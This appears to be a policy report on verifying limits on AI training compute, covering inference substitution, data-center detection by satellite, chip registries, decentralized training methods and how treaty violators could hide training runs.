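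Ruiloba Portilla estimates that cutting training compute by a factor of 10 requires about 25 (10^1.4) times as much inference compute. This is within the range of 10 to 100 that Villalobos and Atkinson estimated earlier. But the figure looks too high for the example given. To score 70% on the graduate-level science test, models trained with about 10^24 FLOP used 1.6 million tokens, about 14 (10^1.16) times the 111,300 used by models trained with 10^25 FLOP. The smaller models probably also need less computation per token, so the increase in inference FLOP could be smaller still.

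A violator can still save computation overall by training a smaller model that needs more computation per question. Suppose the larger model uses 2 × 10^16 FLOP on a hard question and the smaller one uses 25 times as much, an extra 4.8 × 10^17. If training the smaller model saved 9 × 10^24 FLOP, the violator uses less computation in total until it has asked about 19 million such questions. A weapons laboratory with a few thousand hard problems would never reach that number, though a popular chatbot would pass it quickly.

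Ruiloba Portilla nevertheless concludes that inference makes training thresholds less effective but not useless, mainly because it can substitute for training compute only up to a point. In every half-year period examined, extra tokens brought diminishing gains until scores stopped rising. Models with more training compute also did better at any given number of tokens. Ord worried that inference might make a 10^24 model perform like a 10^27 one. At the estimated rate, this would take almost 16,000 times as much inference, and the data suggest that performance would level off long before then.

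The advantage of larger training runs also seems to grow as tasks get harder. Ruiloba Portilla compared two open-weight OpenAI models released on the same day, one trained with nine times as much compute as the other. The larger model gained about five times as much from each additional token on a test of scientific programming, but the smaller model gained more on some easier tests. If dangerous uses resemble long and difficult research, training compute should remain hard to replace.

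This is reasonable evidence against unlimited substitution, but most of it is average scores for leading models on public tests. A violator would instead choose the model and method that worked best for a particular task. The limit may also be rising. Ruiloba Portilla found that the number of tokens a model can use before its score peaks has generally grown. Tillman (2026), in *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling*, reports that some newer models keep improving well beyond the most computation they used on any one task in training, and expects developers to get better at producing this behavior.

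Inference can also feed back into training. A model that thinks for a long time can produce good solutions, and a developer can train another model of similar size to reach them more directly, then repeat the process. Ruiloba Portilla finds this concern harder to dismiss, although the evidence is circumstantial. Developers increasingly train small models on far more text than would be optimal for the training budget alone, which makes inference cheap. The cost of reaching a given score on a common set of tests has been falling by a median of 73-fold a year. That rate is very uncertain, since other ways of averaging the same data give anything from 27-fold to 32,000-fold, and it reflects cheaper hardware as well as better software. If the process works well, most of the computation behind a new model could be inference, which a limit on training FLOP might not count.

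### What could slow the trend, and why ten years is too far to project

Limits on data could slow software progress. Data was the largest source of gains in Patel and Han's experiments, but nobody is producing another internet's worth of text, and careful selection can improve a fixed body of text only so much. Synthetic data might fill the gap, though Patel and Han did not test whether it does. They say they have no active reason to expect a stall.

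Compute could also limit software progress, because researchers need chips to test their ideas. Davidson notes in *Updates from METR report* (2026) that faster AI-assisted research at Anthropic has not yet hit this limit, which rules out the strongest versions of the argument but not a later bottleneck. If training runs stopped growing, developers would also lose the improvements that emerge only at larger scales.

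Some recent gains may have been one-time events. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024) observes that OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, and that Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. The later change may have come from Anthropic adopting large-scale reinforcement learning after OpenAI did. In that case, each company's pace doubled once and is not doubling every year.

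Progress could also speed up. Pachocki thinks AI could conceivably bring a rapid series of fundamental advances in pretraining as soon as 2027, as it has in mathematics. Patel and Han relay the researcher Ryan Greenblatt's view that many past improvements in training data are of a kind that automated researchers could find by trial and error.

Forces could plausibly push *g* up or down, so there is little reason to expect it to stay constant for a decade, and the formula gives strange results if it does. If the compute needed fell tenfold a year, a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP now would take 10^16 in ten years, or 25 seconds on one H100. Even at threefold a year, it would take about 1.7 × 10^21 FLOP, enough to train a model with 3 billion parameters on 95 billion tokens. A model that small probably could not match everything a frontier model does today. Ruiloba Portilla cites work by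 Huang and colleagues, who found a size below which models cannot learn rare and complex tasks even with unlimited data. Broad abilities therefore probably have a minimum compute requirement, though nobody knows what it is, and narrower abilities could have much lower minimums.

Small errors in *g* also compound. After five years, yearly gains of 1.9 and 3 give estimates of the computation needed that differ by a factor of 10, which negotiators could perhaps allow for with a cautious threshold. After ten years, the estimates differ by a factor of almost 100. The violator would still need around 50 H100s for 100 days at the slower rate, while a single chip could finish the run in seven weeks at the faster one.

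## Why the largest training runs get easier to see and fixed-size runs harder

Even if software stopped improving, a training run of 10^26 FLOP would become easier to hide, because each new generation of chips does more calculation per dollar and per watt. Frontier runs have become harder to hide, because developers have raised their training compute faster than chips have improved, and the biggest AI sites now draw about a gigawatt. Physical signatures (the buildings, power use, heat and chip purchases that outsiders can observe) are therefore fading if an agreement covers everything above a fixed compute threshold, but not if it covers only the largest runs.

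### The physical size of a 10^26 FLOP run

Two formulas turn a quantity of computation into something an inspector could look for:

chips = FLOP / (peak speed × utilization × time)

power = chips × watts per chip, including cooling

Utilization is the share of its peak speed that a chip achieves in a real run. At the usual 40%, a run of 10^26 FLOP that lasts 90 days, or 7.8 million seconds, needs

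10^26 / (10^15 × 0.4 × 7.8 × 10^6) ≈ 32,000 H100s.

Each H100 is rated at 700 watts. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a data center draws roughly twice the rated power of its chips, because servers, networking and cooling also need electricity. At that ratio, the run draws 1.4 kilowatts per chip and 45 megawatts in total. Epoch AI uses a multiplier of 2.5 in a separate estimate of worldwide demand, which would give 56 megawatts.

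Newer chips already use less power for the same computation. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, has computing capacity equal to 1.02 million H100s and supplies 824 megawatts to its computing equipment, or about 0.8 kilowatts per H100-equivalent. At that rate, the same run needs 26 megawatts for the equipment and about 36 with cooling and other overheads. It would use about 13,000 of Nvidia's GB200 chips, each about 2.5 times as fast as an H100. Epoch AI puts the capital cost of an AI data center at $38 billion per gigawatt of computing equipment, so a site just big enough for this run would cost around $1 billion.

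### The same run in 2031 and 2036

Projecting these figures requires a rate of chip improvement. Epoch AI divided the combined performance of all AI chips sold each quarter by what buyers spent on them. From 2023 to 2025, performance per dollar rose about 49% a year after inflation, with a 90% confidence interval of 36% to 66%.

Energy efficiency seems to have improved at nearly the same pace, since the cost of AI chips per watt has stayed almost flat. A rough check supports this. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months and the record for power every ten, which implies that computing per watt at the largest sites has grown about 43% a year.

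The table applies the 49% rate to chips, power and cost, starting from the Abilene figures. The chip counts are based on a chip costing about as much as it does now. If Nvidia keeps making chips faster and more expensive, a run will need fewer chips than the table shows, but its power and total cost will be about the same as in the table.

| End of | Chips | Power with cooling | Power if chips improve by 66% or 36% a year | Cost of the site |
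|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 13,000 | 36 MW | | $1 billion |
| 2031 | 1,700 | 5 MW | 3 or 8 MW | $135 million |
| 2036 | 240 | 0.7 MW | 0.2 or 1.7 MW | $18 million |

Five megawatts is a normal supply for a factory or a large hospital. An ordinary large office building draws about one megawatt, and the run falls below that level in late 2035. At the slower rate this happens in 2038, and at the faster rate in 2034.

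The assumptions about number format and run length matter about as much as the rate. The calculations above use 16-bit arithmetic, but Epoch AI believes that most frontier runs now use 8-bit numbers, which an H100 processes twice as fast. If utilization holds up, that halves the chips and power needed. Epoch AI's price-performance measure weights speed by the number of bits, so gains from any further move to shorter numbers would be in addition to the 49%. A violator willing to wait nine months instead of three needs a third as many chips. With both changes, a 10^26 FLOP run takes about 6 megawatts today and drops below one megawatt around the middle of 2031.

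These figures assume a fixed number of FLOP. If software efficiency also triples each year, a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP now would need only about 20 kilowatts in 2031.

### The growth of the largest sites

In August 2024, the largest AI data center that Epoch AI tracks had a capacity of 80,000 H100-equivalents. The largest had 470,000 by the end of 2025 and passed a million in mid-2026. It is now Colossus 2, run by SpaceXAI in Memphis, Tennessee. Epoch AI's data center page lists its capacity as 1.1 million H100-equivalents, while Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* gives 1.5 million, so these figures are approximate. Meta's Hyperion site should reach 3.7 million by January 2028 if construction stays on schedule.

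The compute used for frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. Better chips and longer runs account for part of that growth, but the rest has required more hardware, which makes the largest runs easier to see. The largest site by power, which Amazon built for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, supplies just over a gigawatt to its computing equipment. That is 40 times what a 10^26 FLOP run needs on current chips. If the record for site power keeps growing 2.3-fold a year and the power needed for a 10^26 FLOP run falls by a third each year, the ratio will be about 470 in two years.

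### How outsiders find a data center

Epoch AI's Frontier Data Centers Hub is the best public evidence of how much of this an observer can see without anyone's permission. *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* reported that the project began in November 2025 with 13 American sites, which held about 15% of the world's AI computing capacity. It now covers 96 sites, mostly in the United States.

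Researchers start with leads from news stories, company announcements and local records, then search satellite images for three features that together distinguish an AI data center from a warehouse or factory. Chips give off so much heat that the cooling units usually sit outside or on the roof, where their fans are visible from above. Backup diesel generators stand in rows along the walls. There is nearly always a substation nearby, because even sites with their own power plants tend to connect to the grid eventually.

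A statistical model then uses the type of cooling unit and the number and diameter of its fans to estimate how much heat the site can remove, and so how much power its computers can use. At a Google building in Omaha, for instance, the researchers counted seven cooling towers with two 5.5-meter fans each, and the model estimated 210.5 megawatts of cooling. A permit listing the towers' water flow implied almost exactly the same figure. The researchers convert the power estimate into a number of chips by assuming that the site uses whatever hardware its owner was buying at the time.

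Permits also help researchers estimate how much power a data center will use. Diesel generators pollute, so a data center in the United States normally needs an air quality permit, which lists the number and size of its generators. Grid operators also announce large new connections. For Abilene, the researchers compared six sources, which gave figures of 139 to 190 megawatts per building, and settled on 147.

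The cooling model's estimates were 77% to 118% of other available figures, and the researchers think 80% of their power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the truth. But they tuned the model on those same comparison figures, so it may do worse on unfamiliar sites. The estimates also depend on identifying the cooling equipment correctly. At a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, the researchers first mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and got 1.5 gigawatts, which is unrealistic for a building of that size. Errors like these are tolerable for a verifier concerned with frontier runs, who can recognize an enormous site without knowing its power to within 20%.

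Coverage is a bigger weakness. As of December 3, 2026, the database held an estimated 46% of the world's operating AI computing capacity, with a 90% interval of 30% to 79%. Epoch AI has concentrated on the biggest sites and on one country, so a government with its own satellites and intelligence services could presumably find many more. But some of the gap would be hard for anyone to close. Amazon's standard buildings show no obvious fans and can still hold tens of thousands of chips, and Epoch AI says that many sites under 100 megawatts could add up to a significant share of the total. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* points out that Epoch AI's published method does not explain in detail how to analyze the images, which would make it harder for a second party to repeat the work.

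A Chinese site is a better test of what a foreign observer could do. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* follows a data center in Inner Mongolia from land clearing in October 2023. The researchers judged that the first building was running by June 2025 because it was structurally complete and colored streaks in the image suggested spinning fans. At other times they relied on water vapor above the cooling towers and cars parked outside. They put the site at 170 megawatts and 81,000 H100-equivalents by August 2026. A rival state would have had about 20 months' warning before any chips were running, far better than most arms control evidence provides. But Huawei was not hiding the project, which opened with an official ceremony, and a local government announcement helped the researchers date a later building. It is unknown how well the method would work against an owner who covered the fans or disguised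 the site as a factory.

A threshold-size run is much harder to detect in images. Each tower at Google's Omaha building removes about 30 megawatts of heat, so a single tower could cool a 10^26 FLOP run today, and in 2031 the same run would need a small fraction of one. Many factories, hospitals and cold stores have more cooling than that. If the run used an existing building with an adequate power connection, there would be no construction work to see either. AI analysis may make it cheaper to search images for small sites, but it can't detect features that the images don't show.

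Large sites also make training runs easier to hide. Colossus 2 could complete a 10^26 FLOP run in under three days, or in 90 days with 3% of its chips, and neither would change how its roof looks. Epoch AI often doesn't know who is using a data center, let alone for what.

### How many runs cross a fixed line

As the cost of a training run of a given size falls, more developers can afford one. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) projects the total compute that developers will use for training and divides it among models of different sizes based on past patterns. It forecasts that 103 to 306 models will exceed 10^25 FLOP, the European threshold, by the end of 2028, up from about 30 in April 2025. For 10^26 FLOP, it forecasts 45 to 148 models, up from about two.

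The last full public count, by Epoch AI, ends in mid-2025. It lists 33 models above 10^25 FLOP and another 22 that Epoch thought were below that threshold but might be above it. In April 2026, Bertuzzi wrote in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models would probably exceed the threshold in the coming months. If they did, the total is now well above 50, and the bottom of Kumar and Manning's range looks easy to reach by 2028.

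Nobody has a firm count of the models above the compute threshold, even though these models are published and their developers want customers. Many companies no longer say how much compute they used, so Epoch AI often has to infer it from test scores. When it tried this on models whose compute it knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, which is enough to put many models on the wrong side of the threshold.

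For the higher threshold, Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 30 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. The 2030 figure is very uncertain, ranging from 61 in the low scenario to 528 in the high one, but the count rises quickly in every scenario. Both forecasts leave out unannounced models, which would worry a verifier most.

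If the threshold rises with the largest training run, the number of new models above it each year may stay nearly constant. When Kumar and Manning counted only models trained with at least a tenth of the compute of the largest run to date, their median forecast stayed at 14 to 16 new models a year through 2028. Inspectors could plausibly follow each of those runs, but with hundreds they would have to rely mostly on automated reports and spot checks.

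### The world's chips and the share one run needs

Chip companies had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents of AI computing capacity by the end of 2025, and perhaps 16 million were in operation, according to *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)*. New capacity has since grown about 2.5-fold a year. If the total has kept pace, it is now around 50 million. That is in line with AI 2027's older *Compute Forecast*, which projected 100 million by the end of 2027.

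A 90-day run of 10^26 FLOP takes 32,000 H100-equivalents. That was 0.16% of all the capacity sold by the end of 2025, and it is about 0.06% of 50 million H100-equivalents. A run of 10^25 FLOP needs a tenth as many. To rule out enough unregistered chips for one 10^26 FLOP run, a verifier would have to account for all but one part in 1,600 of the world's capacity, and that standard gets 2.5 times stricter each year the stock grows at this rate. Public estimates are far less precise. Most of Epoch AI's figures for individual chip types have 90% intervals that span a factor of two.

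Ownership of AI chips is at least concentrated, which makes most of the stock easy to locate. Five American companies own more than 70% of it, and Google alone owns about a quarter, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*. Of the AI computing capacity sold since 2022, 72% has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. A registry could cover most of the world's AI chips by dealing with a few dozen firms.

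US export controls show how large the remainder can get. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers moved between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a median of 660,000. Indictments and investigative reporting alone point to nearly 300,000. That many chips could carry out nine 10^26 FLOP runs at the same time, and 660,000 could carry out twenty. Export controls are an imperfect guide to a treaty, because China had not agreed to report these chips. But American officials were trying to stop the trade, and far more chips still got through than a threshold-size run needs.

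### What could slow the divergence

Frontier sites cannot keep growing at the recent pace for long. If the power demand of the largest site kept doubling every ten months, it would reach about 66 gigawatts by the end of 2031. All the AI chips sold through 2025 would draw about 30 gigawatts if they ran at once, close to the peak demand of New York State. Well before 2031, developers would have to split their largest runs between sites or accept slower growth.

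Money may run short sooner. In Epoch AI's central scenario from 2025, the hardware for the largest training run costs $200 billion in 2030, while in its conservative scenario spending levels off at $30 billion. In June 2026 Epoch AI found that capital spending by the five largest American cloud companies was on course to exceed their operating cash flow within months. A later case study of Anthropic nonetheless concluded that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle. Growth in the capacity sold each quarter has already slowed, from about sixfold in 2023 to 2.5-fold a year since, and Epoch AI sees weak signs of a further slowdown.

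Slower growth at the frontier would do little to help a verifier enforce a fixed threshold. Even if no site ever exceeded today's maximum of one gigawatt, frontier runs would still be easy to see from orbit, and the power needed for a threshold-size run would keep falling, from a fortieth of the largest site's power now to about a 290th in 2031.

Only slower chip progress would make small runs easier to detect, and recent data shows that it is possible. Chip price-performance rose just 6% a year between early 2023 and the middle of 2024, then roughly doubled within a year as buyers moved to Nvidia's next generation. If the slow rate returned for good, a 10^26 FLOP run would still draw 27 megawatts in 2031. A lasting return to that rate seems unlikely while so much money is going into chip design, but three years of data is too little to support a confident ten-year projection in either direction.

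Longer runs complicate matters, because they reduce the number of chips needed at any moment. Developers have been lengthening frontier runs by about 1.4-fold a year, and Epoch AI argues that this will soon stop paying. Suppose a developer wants the best possible model by a certain date and has to choose its chips and methods when the run begins. Starting *d* years ahead gives it *d* years of computation, but with technology that is worse by a factor of *g*^*d*, where *g* is the combined yearly improvement in hardware and software. The useful computation is proportional to

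*d* / *g*^*d*,

which is greatest when *d* = 1 / ln *g*. With hardware improving 1.35-fold a year and software threefold, *g* is about 4 and the best length is 8.6 months. Epoch AI's 90% interval runs from about 6 to 14 months, and it expects frontier runs to reach the limit around 2027. After that, developers who want to keep increasing their training compute at the same rate will have to add chips faster, which would make frontier runs more conspicuous still, unless they spread the chips over several sites.

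A violator makes the same calculation with different priorities. Stretching a 10^26 FLOP run from 90 days to 8.6 months cuts its power on current chips from 36 megawatts to about 12, but gives an informant or inspector almost six more months to expose it. The violator would usually do better to start later, with improved chips and methods, than to stretch the run further. A state that cares more about secrecy than speed might still choose a smaller site and a run that lasts for years.

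## Training spread over many sites

A training run that draws 36 megawatts in one building is much easier to find than one using the same chips spread across many small buildings. Until recently this difference hardly mattered, because chips training the same model had to exchange so much data that they needed to be close together. Methods published since 2023 have cut that traffic by a factor of hundreds or more. A developer still needs the chips, and usually more of them than before, but the size of a site is now weaker evidence of what its owner can train.

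### Why training normally needs fast links

Most large training runs use data parallelism, in which several groups of chips each hold a copy of the model, process different parts of the data, and compute how every parameter should change. The groups then average these changes, called gradients, and update every copy before the next step. Each exchange involves about as many numbers as the model has parameters, and a run can have hundreds of thousands of steps.

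Inside a data center, connections carry hundreds of gigabits a second. A typical home connection uploads at about 60 megabits. For a model with 72 billion parameters, sending one 32-bit number per parameter at that speed takes

72 × 10^9 × 32 / (60 × 10^6) = 38,400 seconds,

or about 10.7 hours. By the estimate in Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025), training the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek V3 this way would take 5,000 years.

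Ordinary training also proceeds in lockstep, so one slow or broken machine holds up all the others. Even in a purpose-built data center, one of Meta's Llama 3 runs had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026, *Agora*). Machines scattered over the internet fail and disconnect far more often.

### Local steps, smaller updates and overlap

The best-known way around these limits is DiLoCo, short for Distributed Low-Communication, which Google DeepMind researchers introduced in 2023. It works in rounds:

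1. Every site starts with the same parameters.
2. Each site trains alone on its own data for *H* steps.
3. Each site sends the difference between its old and new parameters.
4. A coordinator averages the differences and uses the result to update the shared model.
5. Every site downloads the new model and begins again.

Sites communicate once every *H* steps, so traffic falls by a factor of *H*. DiLoCo raised *H* as high as 500 with only a small loss of quality.

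Each update can also be much smaller. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a 72-billion-parameter model trained over the internet. Each participant sent only the 64 largest of every 4,096 values in an update, using 2 bits for each value and 12 bits for its position. That makes 896 bits instead of 131,072, a 146-fold reduction. Participants stored most of what they left out and added it to later updates. With 150-fold compression, the 10.7-hour transfer takes about 4 minutes.

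It is unclear how far updates can be compressed. *A Link Budget for Learning* (Reddy, 2026) found in simulations that a tiny model trained to completion needed about 5 bits per value, while a small language model early in training tolerated 1 bit. The paper did not measure what a language model needs late in training, when updates may have to be more precise.

The chips can keep working during the remaining communication. A 2025 version, Streaming DiLoCo, divides the model into fragments and sends them at different times. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), by a Google team, also lets sites run at different speeds. A central program merges updates from whichever sites have sent them, and a site that drops out can rejoin later. The method matched ordinary training on models of up to 9 billion parameters and worked with a mix of older and newer chips. *Factored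 Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) relaxes the process further by letting the copies of the model stay slightly different after each exchange.

Spreading a run out still wastes some computation. Epoch AI estimates from published experiments that a developer using eight sites instead of one needs 1.5 times as much compute for the same result. If every further eightfold increase in sites multiplies the requirement by 1.5 again, 10,000 sites would need about six times as much compute as one site, though that is a long extrapolation from small experiments. Google's tests suggest a smaller loss, since models trained with its newest method averaged 64.1% on a set of benchmarks, against 64.4% for ordinary training. But benchmark averages are noisy, and a moderate loss of compute might not show up in them.

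### One company linking giant sites

Large AI companies would spread training over many sites mainly to get enough electricity. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes a hypothetical 10-gigawatt run spread over 23 American sites, each near a gas power plant with 300 to 800 megawatts of spare capacity. A 4,800-kilometer fiber network would connect them for about $410 million, less than 1% of the cost of building the data centers. The links would be fast enough for the sites to synchronize after every step, so they would not need DiLoCo. Epoch AI expects companies to prefer single campuses while they can get enough power for them, and to link sites for runs above about 10 gigawatts.

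Some developers already train models across several data centers. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* lists GPT-4.5 and Gemini 1.5 as examples, although the distances between the sites are not public. More recently, *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reported that Google had trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four US regions over links of 2 to 5 gigabits a second. In a simulation with eight data centers, the paper's method needed 0.84 gigabits a second, compared with 198 for conventional training.

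This case is the least worrying for a verifier. A site of several hundred megawatts is still easy to see from orbit, and its owner is usually known. But the upper limit on a single training run now depends on all the sites a company can connect, not just the largest. An agreement that capped the size of each data center would therefore not cap the size of training runs. Inspectors would also have to add up each owner's chips and find out which sites were working on the same model.

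### Volunteers pooling their hardware

Several startups want to train models on hardware that many independent people contribute. Epoch AI found that the compute used in the largest such runs had grown 600,000-fold since 2020, or about 20-fold a year, while frontier training compute was growing about fivefold a year. But at the end of 2025, the largest of these runs were around 1,000 times smaller than frontier runs. If both trends continued, these runs would catch up in about five and a half years.

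Epoch AI concludes that decentralized training networks will not catch up with the frontier this decade, because it doubts they can keep growing at their recent rate for long enough. It used two earlier projects to estimate how much hardware a network might attract. Folding@home, in which volunteers simulated proteins on their own computers, peaked at 2.43 × 10^18 operations a second. A network of that size could complete a run of about 2 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days. Bitcoin's network has about $30 billion of equipment, and the same money spent on AI could support a run of around 3 × 10^27 FLOP. These comparisons suggest that today's networks could grow 30- to 3,000-fold, enough for three to six more years of rapid growth.

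Both comparisons are loose. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* cautions that Folding@home's computations were quite different from AI training. Bitcoin pays its participants, and a volunteer AI project without a similar way to pay people would probably end up closer to Folding@home.

The runs of 2026 have improved more in quality than in size. Covenant-72B was trained on 1.1 trillion tokens, using about 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP. Lidin and colleagues call it the largest run of its kind, but it falls within the range that Epoch AI had already given for 2025. Twentyfold growth would take the top of that range to about 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2026. The model performs well for its size, scoring 67.1% on a broad multiple-choice test, against 65.6% for Meta's Llama 2 70B, a 2023 model trained on nearly twice as much text. Its chips spent about 94% of their time computing, compared with 82% in an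 earlier internet run. *ImportAI 449* (2026) describes it as a model people would have been pleased to use in 2023 or 2024.

Each contributor to Covenant-72B needed at least eight of Nvidia's B200 data center chips, which few private individuals own. The Agora project used mostly consumer graphics cards. Over 40 days, 330 contributed machines and a few of the organizers' own trained a model with 8.6 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens. Machines joined 669 times and left 607 times. Avraham and colleagues report that the network processed 63% as many tokens per unit of computing power as a conventional H100 cluster. The run used about 2.6 × 10^22 FLOP, roughly 1/400 of the European threshold.

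Volunteer projects are fairly easy to find, because they have to recruit strangers. Agora had a public dashboard, and Covenant-72B left a record of its participants on a blockchain. They could be harder to stop. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* describes a future network in which machines coordinate directly, so no single operator could shut it down. No project had fully achieved this by mid-2025, and Agora still used a central service to admit new machines.

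Volunteers could cross a fixed compute threshold even if they never reach the frontier. A network the size of Folding@home could exceed 10^25 FLOP in 100 days, though not 10^26. Epoch AI infers that such projects limit how small a model regulators can control, at least if enforcement depends on training happening in large data centers.

### A state dispersing its own chips

A government that wanted to break an agreement could scatter its own chips and, unlike a volunteer project, would not need to advertise for participants. Rahman (2026) at MIRI found in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* that distributed training could exceed proposed compute thresholds on hardware below the registration limits, at extra cost. The estimate relies on a simulator that extrapolates from published experiments to scales nobody has tried.

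Rahman also rated six possible responses. The ratings are judgments and not measurements.

| Response | Against private groups | Against states | Burden on others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registry with location checks | High | Medium | Low |
| Rewards for whistleblowers | High | Low | Very low |
| Registration by memory as well as speed | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Short-notice inspections | Medium | Medium | Low |
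| Caps on internet speed | High | Low | Extreme |
| Traffic monitoring by internet providers | Very low | Very low | Medium |

Rahman recommends everything except the speed caps and the traffic monitoring.

A chip registry directly addresses the problem, because a dispersed run needs at least as many chips as a concentrated one. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) proposes that the parties locate and start tracking a very large share of existing AI chips as soon as an agreement begins. If chips could also prove their locations, many ceasing to report at once would be a warning sign. The registry's weakness is chips that never enter it. Missing 1% of chips matters less if a violator would have to gather them in one place to use them, but low-communication training makes that less necessary. Newer methods can also combine different generations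 of hardware, so old unregistered chips remain useful to a violator for longer.

Whistleblowers become more valuable as the number of sites grows, because each site needs people to buy, install and repair equipment, and any of them could report it. Rahman proposes a program for reporting unauthorized training, modeled on the US Securities and Exchange Commission's, which pays informants 10% to 30% of the resulting penalties and protects them from retaliation. The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, a bill the US Senate has passed, would offer similar rewards for reporting illegal chip exports. Rahman's program would need no new technology, but US rewards may do little to persuade a technician in a closed country whose family could face reprisals, which is presumably why the rating against states is low.

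MIRI has also changed its own proposed treaty. The original text would have required registering any cluster with more computing capacity than 16 H100s. The revision adds clusters with more than 1,280 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory, the amount in 16 H100s. A site that trains alone between exchanges normally holds a full copy of the model, so its memory limits the size of model it can handle. MIRI estimates that the change would force a violator to operate about five times as many sites. In its April summary, MIRI said that costs would nearly double, but in the full paper in May, Rahman put the increase at roughly 50% for a model of 10^25 FLOP. Either way, the rule mainly helps by making a secret operation larger and so easier for informants and investigators to discover. Ordinary research workstations would stay below the limit.

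Inspectors who arrive at short notice could find evidence at one site that leads them to others. Rahman advises inspecting suspected sites at the same time, since training that uses newer methods can continue after losing some of its machines. As a precedent, Rahman cites New START, which allowed each side up to 18 inspections a year, but those inspections were of declared facilities. Searching an ordinary building on suspicion is more intrusive, and inspectors need a reason to choose it.

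Financial investigators could help detect large training runs spread over many sites, because such runs still cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Rahman thinks purchases of this size are easy to detect when private companies in market economies make them. A state can hide them more easily in a military or intelligence budget.

### Work split between cloud providers

A developer without its own chips could divide a training run among several cloud accounts or companies so that no single job reaches the reporting threshold. Researchers call this compute structuring, after "structuring", the splitting of bank transactions to avoid reporting rules. Seferis and Fist argue in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* (2026) that providers could usually detect it by combining records, most of which they already have.

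Seferis and Fist's approach requires providers to verify who their customers are, record the hardware, time and network traffic each job uses, and report large jobs to each other or to a regulator, all without access to a customer's code or data. Someone could then compare reports across companies and add up jobs that appear to belong together. The approach depends on there being fewer than ten providers able to support frontier training. Seferis and Fist think the main obstacle is political, because the United States, the European Union and China would have to coordinate.

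There is less evidence on how well this would work against a customer who tries to disguise a job. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites classifiers that identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten kinds of model, but only in cooperative settings. Accuracy falls when training is spread across providers, and nobody has systematically tested the classifiers against deliberate evasion.

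Seferis and Fist aim to slow such runs, not to stop every one. They count monitoring as a success if it stretches a frontier run from at most about 18 months to three years or more, because the frontier will have advanced by then. This standard is reasonable while development continues, but not under an agreement that freezes the frontier. None of these records would cover a state that uses its own chips.

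### How much concentrated ownership helps

The researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz think fears about decentralized training are overstated. They told Transformer, in *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*, that only around a dozen companies own data centers with enough compute to train frontier models, even across several locations. Governments could track those companies' chip purchases wherever the chips end up. Linking secret sites would also require large fiber projects that are easy to notice.

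The ownership argument is strong for frontier runs, because nobody can quietly acquire a million H100-equivalents. The fiber argument has weakened since Google trained a 12-billion-parameter model over a few gigabits a second, which existing connections between data centers can often supply. However, that model is far smaller than a frontier one.

Concentrated ownership of chips is much less reassuring for a training run that only just reaches a threshold. Such a run needs a tiny share of the world's chips, even if spreading it over many sites makes it much less efficient, so a registry could cover every large company and still miss the chips it uses. That share shrinks as the world's stock of chips grows, so for fixed thresholds this gap in coverage is probably growing, even though volunteer training projects remain far behind the frontier.

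Reinforcement learning could spread training over even more sites. Much of the work is generating attempts at problems, which machines can do separately, using slightly outdated copies of the model. In the 2025 INTELLECT-2 project, more than 800 machines contributed to such a run over the internet, and those generating attempts used four times as much compute as those updating the model. To an outside observer, machines generating attempts would look much like machines serving customers.

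## The spread of advanced chip manufacturing

A registry can expose a hidden or dispersed training run only if it lists nearly every chip, and the list is easiest to start at the factory. That looks feasible today because a few companies in the United States and allied countries dominate every step in making advanced AI chips. China is working to replace all of them. It remains far behind, but even a small output matters if the compute threshold is fixed, since a 90-day training run of 10^26 FLOP needs only about 32,000 H100-equivalents.

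### From design to finished chip

Most AI computing capacity comes from one designer, Nvidia. Epoch AI expects it to sell 5.9 million AI chips in 2026, equivalent to 23 million H100s. Google's chips added 2 million H100-equivalents in the third quarter, by Epoch AI's count. Chips are convenient to count at the designer because most designers report revenue to investors, and each knows how many chips it ordered and who bought them. China's leading designer, Huawei, made an estimated 800,000 Ascend chips in 2025 and should make 1.5 million in 2026. Its newest chip, the Ascend 950, does about half as much arithmetic as an H100, so Huawei's 2026 output would equal about 880,000 H100s, less than 4% of Nvidia's.

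The next step, lithography, prints circuits onto a silicon disc called a wafer. The densest circuits need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and the Dutch company ASML makes all the commercial machines that use it, so a verifier could list nearly every EUV machine in the world by asking ASML. According to Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (2025), these machines cost around $250 million each, and the most advanced weigh 180 tons. ASML says it has never sold one to a customer in China.

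Reuters also reported that China had built its own prototype EUV machine in a high-security laboratory in Shenzhen. Former ASML engineers reverse-engineered the company's machines and finished the prototype in early 2025. By December it was generating EUV light but had made no working chips, largely because the team could not get optics as precise as those of ASML's German supplier, Zeiss. The government wants working chips from the prototype by 2028, but people close to the project consider 2030 more realistic.

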